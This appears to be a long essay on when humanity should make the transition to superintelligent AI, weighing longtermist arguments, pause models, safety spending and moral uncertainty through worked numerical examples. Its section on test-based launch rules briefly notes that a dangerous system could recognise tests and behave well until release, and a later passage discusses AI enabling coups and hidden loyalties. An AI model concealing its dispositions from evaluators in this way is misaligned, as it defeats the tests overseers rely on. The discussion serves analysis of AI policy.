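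In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) holds that when an argument assigns a tiny probability to something enormous, the chance that the argument is wrong may be far larger than that probability. A person who is 99% sure of Thorstad's simplest model should therefore still ask what follows if it is wrong.

Thorstad is right that a permanently high risk is incompatible with a vast expected future. But his models imply a small expected future only for people who are very confident that the risk will stay high.

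### How long a benefit can last

Even if humanity survives for a very long time, what people do now may matter for only a small part of that time. Preventing extinction today achieves little for the year 100,000 if another catastrophe strikes in the year 5,000. It also achieves less if another intelligent species would have evolved and built a civilisation in our place.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calls both kinds of occurrence "exogenous nullifying events". After the first one, the state of the world no longer depends on what the original action achieved. The yearly rate of these events therefore works like a discount rate, as background risk does.

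He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 QALYs. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in a thousand years by 2 × 10^−14. To get this figure, he supposes that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point, and works out what fraction of that labour $1 million buys. He chose most of his numbers, including these, to be unfavourable to longtermism.

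In his first model, people start to settle other stars in a thousand years, spread at a tenth of the speed of light and reach an average population of 300 million per star. In his second, they stay on Earth, with welfare at today's level, for up to 500 million years. The table shows the good done by work on existential risk as a multiple of the good done by the health programmes.

| Nullifying events | People settle the stars | People stay on Earth |
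|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 per 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 per 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 per million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 per 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The results change so quickly in the first model because the number of stars people can reach grows with the cube of time. Over part of the range, a benefit that lasts ten times as long does 10,000 times as much good. The two options are equal at a rate of 0.0135% a year if people settle the stars, and at about one event per 83 million years if they don't.

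The second threshold is very demanding, but it depends on Tarsney's assumption that $1 million reduces the risk only very slightly. If the money lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and life on Earth became 100 times as valuable as it is now, the threshold would be 0.6% a year. A ten-year wait that adds five percentage points to the chance of survival has 2.5 trillion times the effect he originally assumed for the money. The wait also gives up far more than $1 million in value, so his thresholds don't apply to it, but his way of accounting for lost benefits does. The yearly risk in the earlier table should include anything that would cancel the gain, not only extinction.

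### Not knowing which option is safer

Tarsney assumes in his models that the work helps at least a little. A more basic worry is that nobody can tell whether an action will make the distant future better or worse.

The philosopher James Lenman pressed this objection in 2000. He imagined a bandit in southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman. She turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. If what people ought to do depends on all the consequences, and most consequences are as unforeseeable as this one, it seems that nobody ever knows what to do.

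Hilary Greaves answered part of the objection in 2016. Even helping someone across a road changes which people are born later, and one of them could be a tyrant. But there is no more reason to expect a tyrant from helping than from not helping, so these possibilities cancel. She thought the difficulty remained where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For instance, saving lives in a poor country affects the size of its population, which could have good or bad effects for centuries.

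A decision to delay a transition is of this harder kind. Delay gives people time for safety work, but it also leaves them exposed to other dangers and might let a more reckless group go first. Suppose a person thinks that waiting ten years would change the chance of survival by between −3 and +5 percentage points. If she accepts +1 as her best estimate, the size of the future makes waiting look very good. If she thinks any single estimate would be arbitrary, a larger future makes both the possible gain and the possible loss more important, but gives her no evidence about which is more likely.

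Greaves and MacAskill, according to Thornley, consider five versions of the cluelessness objection, including those based on arbitrary or imprecise probabilities, and conclude that none defeats their argument. They argue in part that people who don't know what would help can fund research or save their resources for later. That is a good answer for a philanthropist, but it is less useful to a society choosing when to make the transition, because taking time to find out delays it.

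### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Tarsney also considers uncertainty about the numbers in his models. He supposes that there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events will be as rare as one per million years. These two assumptions alone make the work on existential risk 47 times as good as the health programmes. Adding similarly small chances of faster travel and of huge simulated populations makes it about 160 billion times as good.

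The argument now depends on very unlikely scenarios. The first result comes almost entirely from a one-in-a-million possibility. One reviewer told Tarsney that the chance of the most extravagant scenarios might be as low as 10^−1000, which would remove their contribution. Tarsney thought that was overconfident, but admits such judgements are partly subjective.

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it prefers any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, to the certainty of a modest one. Expected value theory is fanatical if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Many people take this as a reason to reject it, at least for very small probabilities.

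Rejecting it has a drawback, as Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2021. Suppose you are certain to live ten more good years, and someone offers you a hundred instead, with a 0.1% risk of getting nothing. Most people would accept. They then repeat the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and your chance of getting them by 0.999. Each new deal looks better than the last, but after 20,000 swaps your chance of getting anything is about one in 490 million.

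One way to avoid that conclusion is to refuse some swap, which means that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a minute drop in the odds. The other is to say that each swap is an improvement but the whole series is not, so that "better than" no longer carries over from one step to the next. Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that people who reject fanaticism face further problems, such as sometimes having to make judgements they know they would reverse if they learned more, whatever they learned.

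Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view. They reply that accepting fanaticism may be the least bad option, and that the probabilities may not be small enough for the problem to arise.

The second reply is much stronger for the timing of a transition than for a donation. A $1 million donation may raise humanity's chance of survival by a few parts in 10^14, while a society that cuts its transition risk from 10% to 5% raises it by one part in 20. People buy insurance against much smaller dangers, so refusing to act on such a chance would be reckless by ordinary standards.

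The case for waiting doesn't need a vast future. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that the yearly risk falls to 0.01% was enough to favour waiting, with no more people than there are now and nobody living beyond the Earth. A case that did need 10^38 simulated people, with only a one-in-a-billion chance that they will ever exist, could still be fanatical, because it would rest on an improbable scenario even if waiting greatly improved the chance of survival.

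### How good the future would be

So far, survival has been worth the same in every scenario. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that the quality of the future may matter at least as much as whether there is one. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, sets out a simple model in which the expected value of the future is

S × F

where S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is how good the future would be if we avoid it, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve.

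Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which are close to MacAskill's views. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, but the future would still be only one-tenth as good as it could be, so the gain would be 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

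These figures show how much room there is for improvement, not how easily people could achieve it. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his argument, and he claims only that work on the quality of the future is about as important as work on survival. The 10% figure is also hard to test, because it compares the futures we might get with ones nobody can yet describe.

Even so, the model matters for a choice about speed. In the simple case, waiting raises S from 90% to 95%. With F at 10%, the whole benefit disappears if waiting also lowers F to about 9.5%, perhaps because a small group uses the time to take permanent control. A wait that left S at 90% but raised F to about 10.6% would be just as valuable as one that only raised S to 95%.

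MacAskill's examples of useful work include reducing the risk that a few people gain too much power, giving AI good values as well as making it obedient, and deciding carefully about space and the rights of digital beings. He would aim for what he calls viatopia rather than any particular ideal society. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people can still choose among many futures.

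The future could also be bad. Suppose there is a 70% chance that survival leads to a future worth +1 and a 30% chance that it leads to one worth −2. The expected value is +0.1, so preventing extinction is good. If the chance of the bad future is 35% instead, the expected value is −0.05, and preventing extinction makes things worse. A larger future makes this choice more important but does not help us estimate the probabilities.

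Counting animals makes the calculation still less certain. In Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), where contributors to *Essays on Longtermism* summarise their chapters, Heather Browning writes that she and Walter Veit think animals' interests are likely to outweigh those of humans in the long run because there are so many more animals, and that many animals suffer a great deal. They think the most effective response is probably to change human values and institutions before these become fixed.

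Greaves and MacAskill accept that a person who expects humanity's future to be bad might regard extinction as the lesser evil. They reply that she still has reason to care about the far future, because she can try to reduce the number of bad lives in it. Their reply preserves strong longtermism, but it supports waiting only if a slower transition would lead to a better society.

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden challenge the special importance of extinction. They compare the share of future lives that a disaster destroys with the share of present lives. For extinction, both shares are 100%. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population never recovers, every later generation could also be 10% smaller, so the two shares are again equal. Relative to the present lives lost, extinction destroys more future lives than the smaller disaster only if the population would at least partly recover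 from the smaller one.

They find that standard population models don't guarantee this. If a plague kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, only one of the three models they consider clearly predicts a recovery. If a disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in the same proportion, none does. This seems too pessimistic, since the world's population grew from under a billion to 8 billion in a few centuries, but that growth may not happen again. If they are right, a gentler transition that avoids killing a tenth of humanity could do a tenth as much for the size of the future as one that avoids extinction.

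### From the better outcome to the right choice

A larger expected total makes waiting the better option, but it doesn't follow that people must wait. Greaves and MacAskill fill this gap with their stakes-sensitivity argument. If some of the actions open to a person have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice from her and break no serious moral rule, she ought to perform one of them. They think giving money to prevent pandemics or to guide the development of superintelligent AI meets all three conditions.

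A delay doesn't clearly meet the second condition. A donor gives up some income, whereas an 80-year-old who waits ten years may give up her only chance of a much longer life. The people who choose the date may also be young and healthy, and so impose most of the loss on others.

The third condition may count in favour of waiting. Going ahead exposes 8 billion people to a risk of death that most of them haven't accepted. During a delay, people die of diseases that nobody gave them, while others withhold a technology that might have saved them. Many moral theories treat killing as worse than failing to save. On those theories, a 10% risk of killing everyone could be wrong even if the future were only a few centuries long.

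## What a slower pace buys, and how waiting can fail

Most of the waiting times so far depend on the assumption that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk. Nobody has measured that figure, and it probably changes over time. A year of delay could also have other effects, some of them harmful.

### When another year stops helping

In 2021 Damon Binder worked out a rule for how long to wait, considering only whether humanity survives. Another year of waiting raises the chance that the transition goes well, but exposes everyone to another year of background risk. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the proportional yearly rise in that chance equals the background risk. The rule applies however unevenly safety work progresses.

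Suppose the transition risk is 10% and another year of work would lower it to 9.5%. The chance of success would rise from 90% to 90.5%, a proportional increase of about 0.55%. The extra year is worthwhile if the background risk is below 0.55%. Someone who instead compared the background risk with the 5% proportional fall in the transition risk would wait far too long.

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the rule is to go ahead once the transition risk is just under 1%. A government that cares mainly about its own survival would go sooner. If it thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it should accept a transition risk of nearly 9%. Binder noticed that this could make safety research backfire. If a published technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, such a government might go ahead when it would otherwise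 have waited until a more careful group was ready.

### Dangers that a richer society escapes

Binder's example keeps the background risk constant. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that the risk depends on the level of technology. At some levels, for example, many people might be able to engineer a virus while few could detect one. Faster development means fewer years at each dangerous level, so speeding everything up lowers the total risk, as long as more advanced levels eventually become very safe. If they never do, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed.

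In this model, a society that stops advancing is eventually destroyed, because even a small yearly risk accumulates if it never goes away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

In the newer model, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier one, safety improves because richer people spend more on it. Long-term survival is therefore possible only if η, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. The main illustration sets η at 1.5, technological growth at 2% a year and the present risk of extinction at 0.1% a year. The yearly risk then rises for about another 25 years before falling, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap ten years ahead would raise that chance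 by about 0.7 percentage points. The danger in the newer model comes from technology rather than consumption, which answers one of Thorstad's objections to the earlier model.

The result holds only if safety measures keep up with technology. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety policy improves at a fixed pace while technology speeds up, and the acceleration turns a fair chance of survival into certain extinction. People who want a slower AI transition usually fear something like this, with laws and safety research falling behind.

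They also consider dangers that come from introducing a technology rather than living with it. Speed alone may make no difference to these dangers, as in Ord's example of a weapon that is equally deadly whenever people invent it. A slower pace is useful when the danger comes from introducing the technology and people can use the extra time to make that step safer. In the simple case, ten years of preparation add five percentage points to the chance of surviving the transition, which is seven times the gain from the ten-year leap. But that comparison depends on assumed rates of safety progress and growth.

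### Learning before a technology spreads

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns over time how harmful a new technology is. They find that the society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as it learns.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for 30 years if it is safe, but has a 20% chance of causing permanent damage of 1,000. After a year, everyone will know whether it is safe.

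| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 40 |
| Wait a year, then adopt if safe | 232 |
| Adopt in a tenth of the economy, then everywhere if safe | 213 |

Adopting everywhere now is better than never adopting, but waiting a year is nearly six times as good as adopting now. The delay sacrifices little and avoids an irreversible loss. If society could withdraw a harmful technology after a year and suffer only a thirtieth of the damage, adopting now would be worth about 233, and waiting would no longer have an advantage.

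The table also assumes that people learn by waiting. Gans (2024) finds that if regulators learn about harms mainly by watching people use the technology, faster adoption is generally better, especially when it is reversible. In that case, the best policy in the example would be the trial in a tenth of the economy.

According to the published abstract of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A more powerful technology offers more, but a mistake also does more harm. Firms adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but is usually not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the paper's tentative recommendation as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions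 in particular sectors.

The argument is strong for harms such as fraud or faulty medical advice, which a society can observe on a small scale. It is weaker for a superintelligent system that might kill everyone, because a single failure could leave no one to learn from it. People would have to learn from weaker systems or from tests.

Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's growth model, in which each year of using AI brings growth and a risk of extinction. Houlden assumed growth of 30% a year, a yearly risk of 1%, and a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In his most favourable case, the pause raised the discounted value of the future by 3.3%. In others, it lowered that value slightly by delaying growth. Pauses looked best when the discount rate was low and people kept benefiting a good deal from becoming richer. He later found a programming error in his estimates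 of the best length of pause. After he corrected it, the best length was above zero in some cases. He cautions against taking the numbers literally, and the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

### A short pause late

A pause is worth more if it comes when researchers can learn most. Bostrom divides the wait into the time before anyone could launch a superintelligent system and the time between having such a system and releasing it widely. Before the system exists, researchers must study weaker ones and guess which methods will still work on it. Once it exists, they can test it under restrictions and use it to help with their work.

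He expects safety work to go very quickly at first and then slow down as researchers solve the easier problems. The table uses his assumed rates for a society that already has the system and faces a 20% risk if it launches today.

| Period | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
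| Next 10 years | 2% | 6.6% |

The first 16 months of work once the system exists remove almost half of the risk. If work before the system exists removes 5% of the risk a year, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years. This is the argument for a short pause late in development rather than a long one early, and Amodei made a similar objection to the pause proposed in 2023.

For a society that already has the system, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Each pause ends exactly when he assumes that progress slows. Nobody knows when the easy problems will run out, so these recommendations are less precise than they look.

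His high death rate matters less here than it did in the simpler timing rule, at least when the risk is moderate. If we use the actual rate of 0.76% a year instead, with no discounting, the best pause is still 1.3 years when the risk starts at 20%, because the slow progress afterwards is not worth the deaths. When the risk starts at 50%, the same change lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

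Someone who cares mainly about the long future would wait much longer. With no pure time preference and a background risk of 0.1% a year, Binder's rule applied to the same schedule gives a wait of about 33 years if the risk starts at 20%. Under these assumptions, waiting is worthwhile even when it removes only 2% of the remaining risk each year. The early burst of progress makes a short pause attractive on both moral views, but the best time to end it depends on which view one holds.

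Bostrom also considers the case where people can speed up the system's arrival. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. Suppose it would normally arrive in five years, work before then removes 5% of the risk a year, and launching today would carry a 20% risk. If people cannot change the arrival date, they should pause for about nine months once they have the system and launch at a risk of 9.4%. If they could build it immediately, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%.

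Living people get the transition four and a half years sooner in exchange for one more percentage point of risk. If only humanity's survival counts, that trade is worthwhile only if the background risk is above about a quarter of a percent a year. This calculation also depends on the burst of progress being just as large after a rushed start. If researchers need the earlier years to develop the tests and restrictions they will use on the finished system, hurrying would make the later pause less valuable.

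The plan needs a developer who can build the system first and then refrain from using it. A company that speeds up its work will probably also make its rivals hurry, and may finish the system with no time to wait.

### Letting tests set the date

In these models, people know how large the risk is, but Bostrom also considers a society that has to find out. When the system first becomes available, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk, and researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

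By the time of the first test, the average risk is 40%. If the system passes, a reasonable estimate falls to about 24%, and if it fails, the estimate rises to 64%. A pass leaves plenty of doubt because even a system with a 40% risk usually passes. Several passes in a row are much stronger evidence of safety.

The society decides which test results would justify a launch instead of choosing a date. Bostrom compares this with the best fixed date in eight scenarios. In one, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people no longer hold back systems that look safe. Testing can therefore make the average launch riskier even though people make better decisions by their own standards.

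The gain in his measure of welfare is below 4% in every scenario, partly because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Better tests would help more. But a dangerous system that could recognise a test might behave well until its release, and if it passed as often as a safe one, nobody could learn anything about the danger from the results. Tests also achieve nothing if the people in charge would launch the system whatever the result.

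### Buying safety with money

A society can also try to get more safety from each year by spending more. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP as people limited their activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19. The comparison is loose, as Jones says, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up.

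His main argument uses the value that American agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the yearly GDP per person of $85,000. A country could reasonably spread such a large cost over ten or twenty years.

The right amount to spend on reducing extinction risk depends on how much the spending lowers it. The model's main case has a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if people born later are given no weight. That would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. At the model's own value of $10 million a life, this reduction is worth only about $33,000 to each person, while the spending would cost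 each person about $134,000. The recommended spending is therefore too high by that valuation, apparently because the model compares the safety gained from ten years of spending with the cost of only one year.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. On average, the recommended amount was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. When he also counted as many future people as are alive today, the average rose to 18.4%.

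The simulations use the same model, so these averages are probably too high as well. The simulations show how much the answer depends on how effective the spending is, but they are not evidence of its effectiveness, because Jones chose the range of values himself. There also may not be enough good researchers or useful experiments to absorb even 1% of GDP.

Where spending money can make a system safe sooner, it is much better than delay for people alive now. About 0.76% of the world's people die each year. If each of them lost only what the $10 million figure covers, a year's delay would have a cost equivalent to $76,000 per person, or nearly a year of American GDP per person. A rich society should therefore pay a great deal to get the same safety a year sooner. But some safety work takes time no matter how much people spend on it. For example, ten thousand researchers cannot observe in one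 month how a system behaves over a year.

### Jobs, institutions and power

A slower transition could also spare people much disruption. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs went on to lose 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. So the same number of job losses may do twice as much harm if they come all at once.

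Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania and estimated in 2009 that losing a job at 40 could take 1 to 1.5 years off a man's life expectancy. If a fast transition did this to a billion workers who would otherwise have escaped it, they would lose about 1.25 billion years of life. The 62 million people who die during a one-year delay would lose about as much if the transition would have given each of them 20 more years. On the existing-people view, easing the shock to workers could justify a year's delay if the transition brought only modest medical progress, but not if it brought lives of 1,400 years.

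Institutions also need time. In 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. Governments took almost 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. At ten times the pace, they would have had a little over two years. AI might help officials draft and check agreements faster, but elections and the growth of trust between rivals would be harder to speed up.

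A slow transition can still be harsh for the people living through it. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Workers had sixty years to adjust, but for most of that time they had no vote and little power to bargain for a share of the gains.

The most lasting benefit of a slower pace might be preventing a small group from taking permanent control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could make coups easier, because their leaders would no longer need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. More time would let legislatures require independent checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems and stop a few people from having sole access to the strongest ones. If a permanent dictatorship would make the future worthless, lowering its probability by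 five percentage points is as good on the total view as lowering the risk of extinction by the same amount. On the existing-people view, preventing dictatorship could be worth less than preventing extinction, since people might still live for centuries under a dictator.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a different danger in 2025, that people could lose their influence gradually, without a coup or any other event that would provoke resistance. A government that relies on AI for its revenue and its army has less reason to care what its citizens want. Extra time would help only if people used it to protect their influence, for instance through ownership and voting rights.

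### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The work may move elsewhere. When President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells in 2001, California's voters responded in 2004 by approving $3 billion for such research. If a pause stopped only the more careful AI developers, others could overtake them. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

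In the simple case, waiting ten years lowers the transition risk from 10% to 5%. If a failed pause would leave the transition to a reckless group with a 20% risk, waiting makes the transition safer only if the chance of failure is below one in three. The case for a pause therefore depends on how likely it is to hold as well as on what people would do with the time.

Countries that agree to stop work can continue in secret or resume later. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The leading nuclear powers stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but in 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with dozens of tests, including the largest human-made explosion ever. AI training is in some ways easier to detect, because the largest runs need huge data centres. Bostrom suggests that America and China could suspend such runs for a limited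 time and let inspectors check that the machines are idle.

A pause on training may also let available computing power build up. Suppose the effective computing power behind the strongest systems normally grows fourfold each year, doubling once from larger budgets and again from better chips and methods. If chips and methods kept improving during a five-year pause, the same budget would buy 32 times as much effective computing power at the end. Developers could then make two and a half years of normal progress in a single jump. The five-year pause would have gained only two and a half years, and nobody would have had experience with the intermediate systems.

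Timing affects support for later pauses too. If people stop too early and learn little, they may refuse to stop again when it would help. And if campaigners predict a disaster that doesn't happen, the public may ignore a later, better-founded warning.

How a pause comes about affects which of these failures is most likely. A leading company can use its lead to do safety work without any new agency or treaty, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, but the leading companies are only a few months apart. A government can enforce a longer pause, and an international agreement can limit where the work can move. But the more completely an authority can stop the work, the more easily the pause can continue after it stops being useful, and the means of enforcing it could also support an oppressive state.

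### Why the launch might always be next year

A society could intend to end a pause and still never do it. This could happen under hyperbolic discounting, in which people care much more about the difference between today and next year than between two distant years. Bostrom compares this with someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Exponential discounting could explain her hesitation only if her discount rate were about 50% a minute.

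Suppose a launch would impose an expected loss of 10 on the day it happens, because it might kill everyone, and bring benefits worth 15 in the following years. Suppose also that people give full weight to what happens today and half weight to everything later.

- A launch today has a value of 7.5 − 10 = −2.5.
- A launch next year has a value of 7.5 − 5 = +2.5.

They therefore sincerely plan to launch next year. But when next year comes, the loss is immediate again and the benefits are still in the future, so they make the same calculation and postpone again. This can go on forever, even if the risk never changes and nobody opposes launching in principle.

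Changes in who holds power can have a similar effect without any such inconsistency. Suppose the risk is 20%, safety work removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, and the people in charge are always around 40, with a 0.2% chance of dying each year. By Bostrom's timing rule without discounting, each group should keep waiting until the risk falls below about 6%, which would take some 60 years. Most of the adults alive at the start would be dead by then, even though no group in charge had a personal reason to stop waiting sooner.

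Competition would probably prevent endless postponement, since somebody else would launch. The danger of endless postponement is greatest when one country or international body controls the date. Whoever controls it could set an end date for the pause in advance and require a fresh vote to extend it, but that might force a launch while the risk was still high. They could instead commit to launching once the system passes certain tests. Bostrom thinks such a rule may in theory be better than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

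## Reaching a judgement when moral views disagree

A person who has to choose a pace may never find out which moral view is right. The example of a two-year delay, the most Amodei hopes developers could gain, shows how far apart the views are and how she might act without knowing which is right.

Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, that 124 million of them will die within two years, and that a transition today has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The figures below follow from these assumptions and others given along the way, not from any published model.

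### How much safer two years must make the transition

On the crude head count used earlier, someone who cares only about people now alive, and counts every death alike, would favour the delay only if it cut the risk by more than about 1.4 percentage points. Each point saves an expected 82 million people, so it would take about 1.5 points to offset the 124 million deaths during the delay. The threshold is slightly lower because a transition today would be expected to kill a tenth of those 124 million anyway.

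This answer depends most on how much longer people would live after a success. If everyone could then expect 1,400 years, counting years instead of deaths lowers the requirement slightly, to 1.2 points. If success would add only 20 years to each life, the requirement falls to 0.13 points. If it would add none, waiting is better for living people even if the risk rises to 10.5%, because they get two more years before facing it.

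On the total view, with no discounting and a future that ends in a billion years, the delay loses two billionths of the future, so the chance of survival has to rise by only about two in a billion to justify the delay. Adding the centuries of life that the 124 million would lose, as if nobody were born in their place, raises the required increase to about 20 in a billion. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the transition has to rise by 0.18 percentage points, about a million times as much as with no background risk.

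At a ρ of 3%, two years of delay reduce the value of the future by about 6%, so the chance of survival has to rise by about 6% to compensate, from 90% to 95.6%. If the chance were already above 94.2%, even raising it to 100% would not be enough. At a ρ of 1%, a rise of 1.8 percentage points from 90% would be enough. These figures also assume that life after the transition is so good that two more years of ordinary life hardly count. If later life is only twice as good as life now, the required rise at a ρ of 3% falls from 5.6 points to 2.5, and if it is no better, waiting requires no gain in safety.

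| View | Rise in the chance of survival needed, from 90% | What changes the answer most |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, every death alike | 1.4 points | Years that success adds to a life |
| Total view, no discounting, a billion years | 0.0000002 points | Background risk |
| Total view, ρ = 3% | 5.6 points | ρ, and how much better later life is |

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, two years of it lower the risk from 10% to 8.1%. That is enough to justify waiting two years for anyone who does not discount, whether she counts only people now alive or future people too. The case is harder if two years lower the risk only to 9%. Waiting then leads to about 31 million more expected deaths among people now alive, so the existing-people view favours going now, while the undiscounted total view still strongly favours waiting.

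### Following the likeliest view

Suppose the person deciding is 60% confident in the existing-people view and 40% confident in the undiscounted total view. The simplest method, known as My Favourite Theory, is to follow the view she finds most likely and ignore the other, so she would go now.

The main objection to following the likelier theory is that it ignores how much is at stake if the other view is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who is 49% confident that an animal species has moral standing, and who could help a person very slightly by doing those animals massive harm. It seems reckless to go ahead just because the likelier theory allows it.

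The method's result also depends on how she divides up her beliefs. The existing-people view comes in versions with different discount rates. If she splits her 60% equally among versions with ρ of 0, 1% and 3%, each gets 20%, and the total view becomes her favourite at 40%. She would now wait, even though she still gives the existing-people view 60% overall.

Johan Gustafsson, who once defended the method, gave it up in 2022. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the method can recommend a series of actions that is worse in expectation than some alternative on every theory the person finds at all plausible. This is a serious fault when setting the pace of a transition, because doing so takes many decisions.

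### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

She could instead treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, she rates how good a choice it is on each view, multiplies each rating by her confidence in that view, and adds up the results. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a version of it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

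To add the results, she needs a common unit. She can use a year of good life for someone alive today, since both of her views value it. If success brings lives of 1,400 years, going now gives living people about 27 billion more expected years than waiting does. On the total view, with a constant population and a billion-year future, waiting gives about 82 million billion more expected years than going now. She should therefore wait unless her confidence in the total view is below about one in three million.

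Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, found that this happens systematically. One of their cases is a risky policy that improves the lives of existing people but makes extinction in the near future more likely. As the number of possible future lives grows, the method's verdict comes to match that of the total view, or of a critical-level view, even when a person has very little confidence in that view. Greaves and Ord say that such a view "overpowers" the others.

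Many people will see that as a reason to reject the method, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with them. Baker (2024) writes in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the method inherits the problem of fanaticism from expected value theory. If a person's one-in-three-million credence in the total view can settle the matter, their other moral beliefs hardly count.

The problem is much smaller if the future is shorter. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, both before and after the transition. Waiting gains about 83 billion years of life on the total view and loses about 10 billion on the existing-people view. She should wait if she is at least 11% confident in the total view. Her confidence is 40%, well above that threshold, so she isn't relying on a tiny probability.

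Finding a common unit for different moral views is also difficult. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people with an average welfare of 50 and one of 16 people with an average of 25. The larger population's total welfare is 200 higher and its average is 25 lower. Someone who divides her confidence equally between the total and average views might conclude that the larger population is better. But the average view does not fix the size of its units. If she multiplies all its values by a million, which leaves its rankings unchanged, the smaller population comes out better.

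The existing-people and total views are easier to compare, because they can assign the same value to a year of life and differ only in whose years they count. Rules such as "never kill an innocent person" are much harder to include in the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant's ethics gives no measure of how many times worse murder is than lying.

### Giving each view an equal scale

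She can rescale each view's numbers before weighting the views by her confidence, so that no view wins just because its numbers are larger. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that the gap in value between the best and worst available options should be the same on every view. If the only options are going now and waiting, she then always follows the view she has more confidence in, which here favours going now.

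A third option is to let a reckless group make the transition today with a 20% risk. The three options score as follows on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Option | Existing-people view | Total view | Weighted 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 100 | 90.9 | 96.4 |
| Wait two years | 97.7 | 100 | 98.6 |
| Let the reckless group go now | 0 | 0 | 0 |

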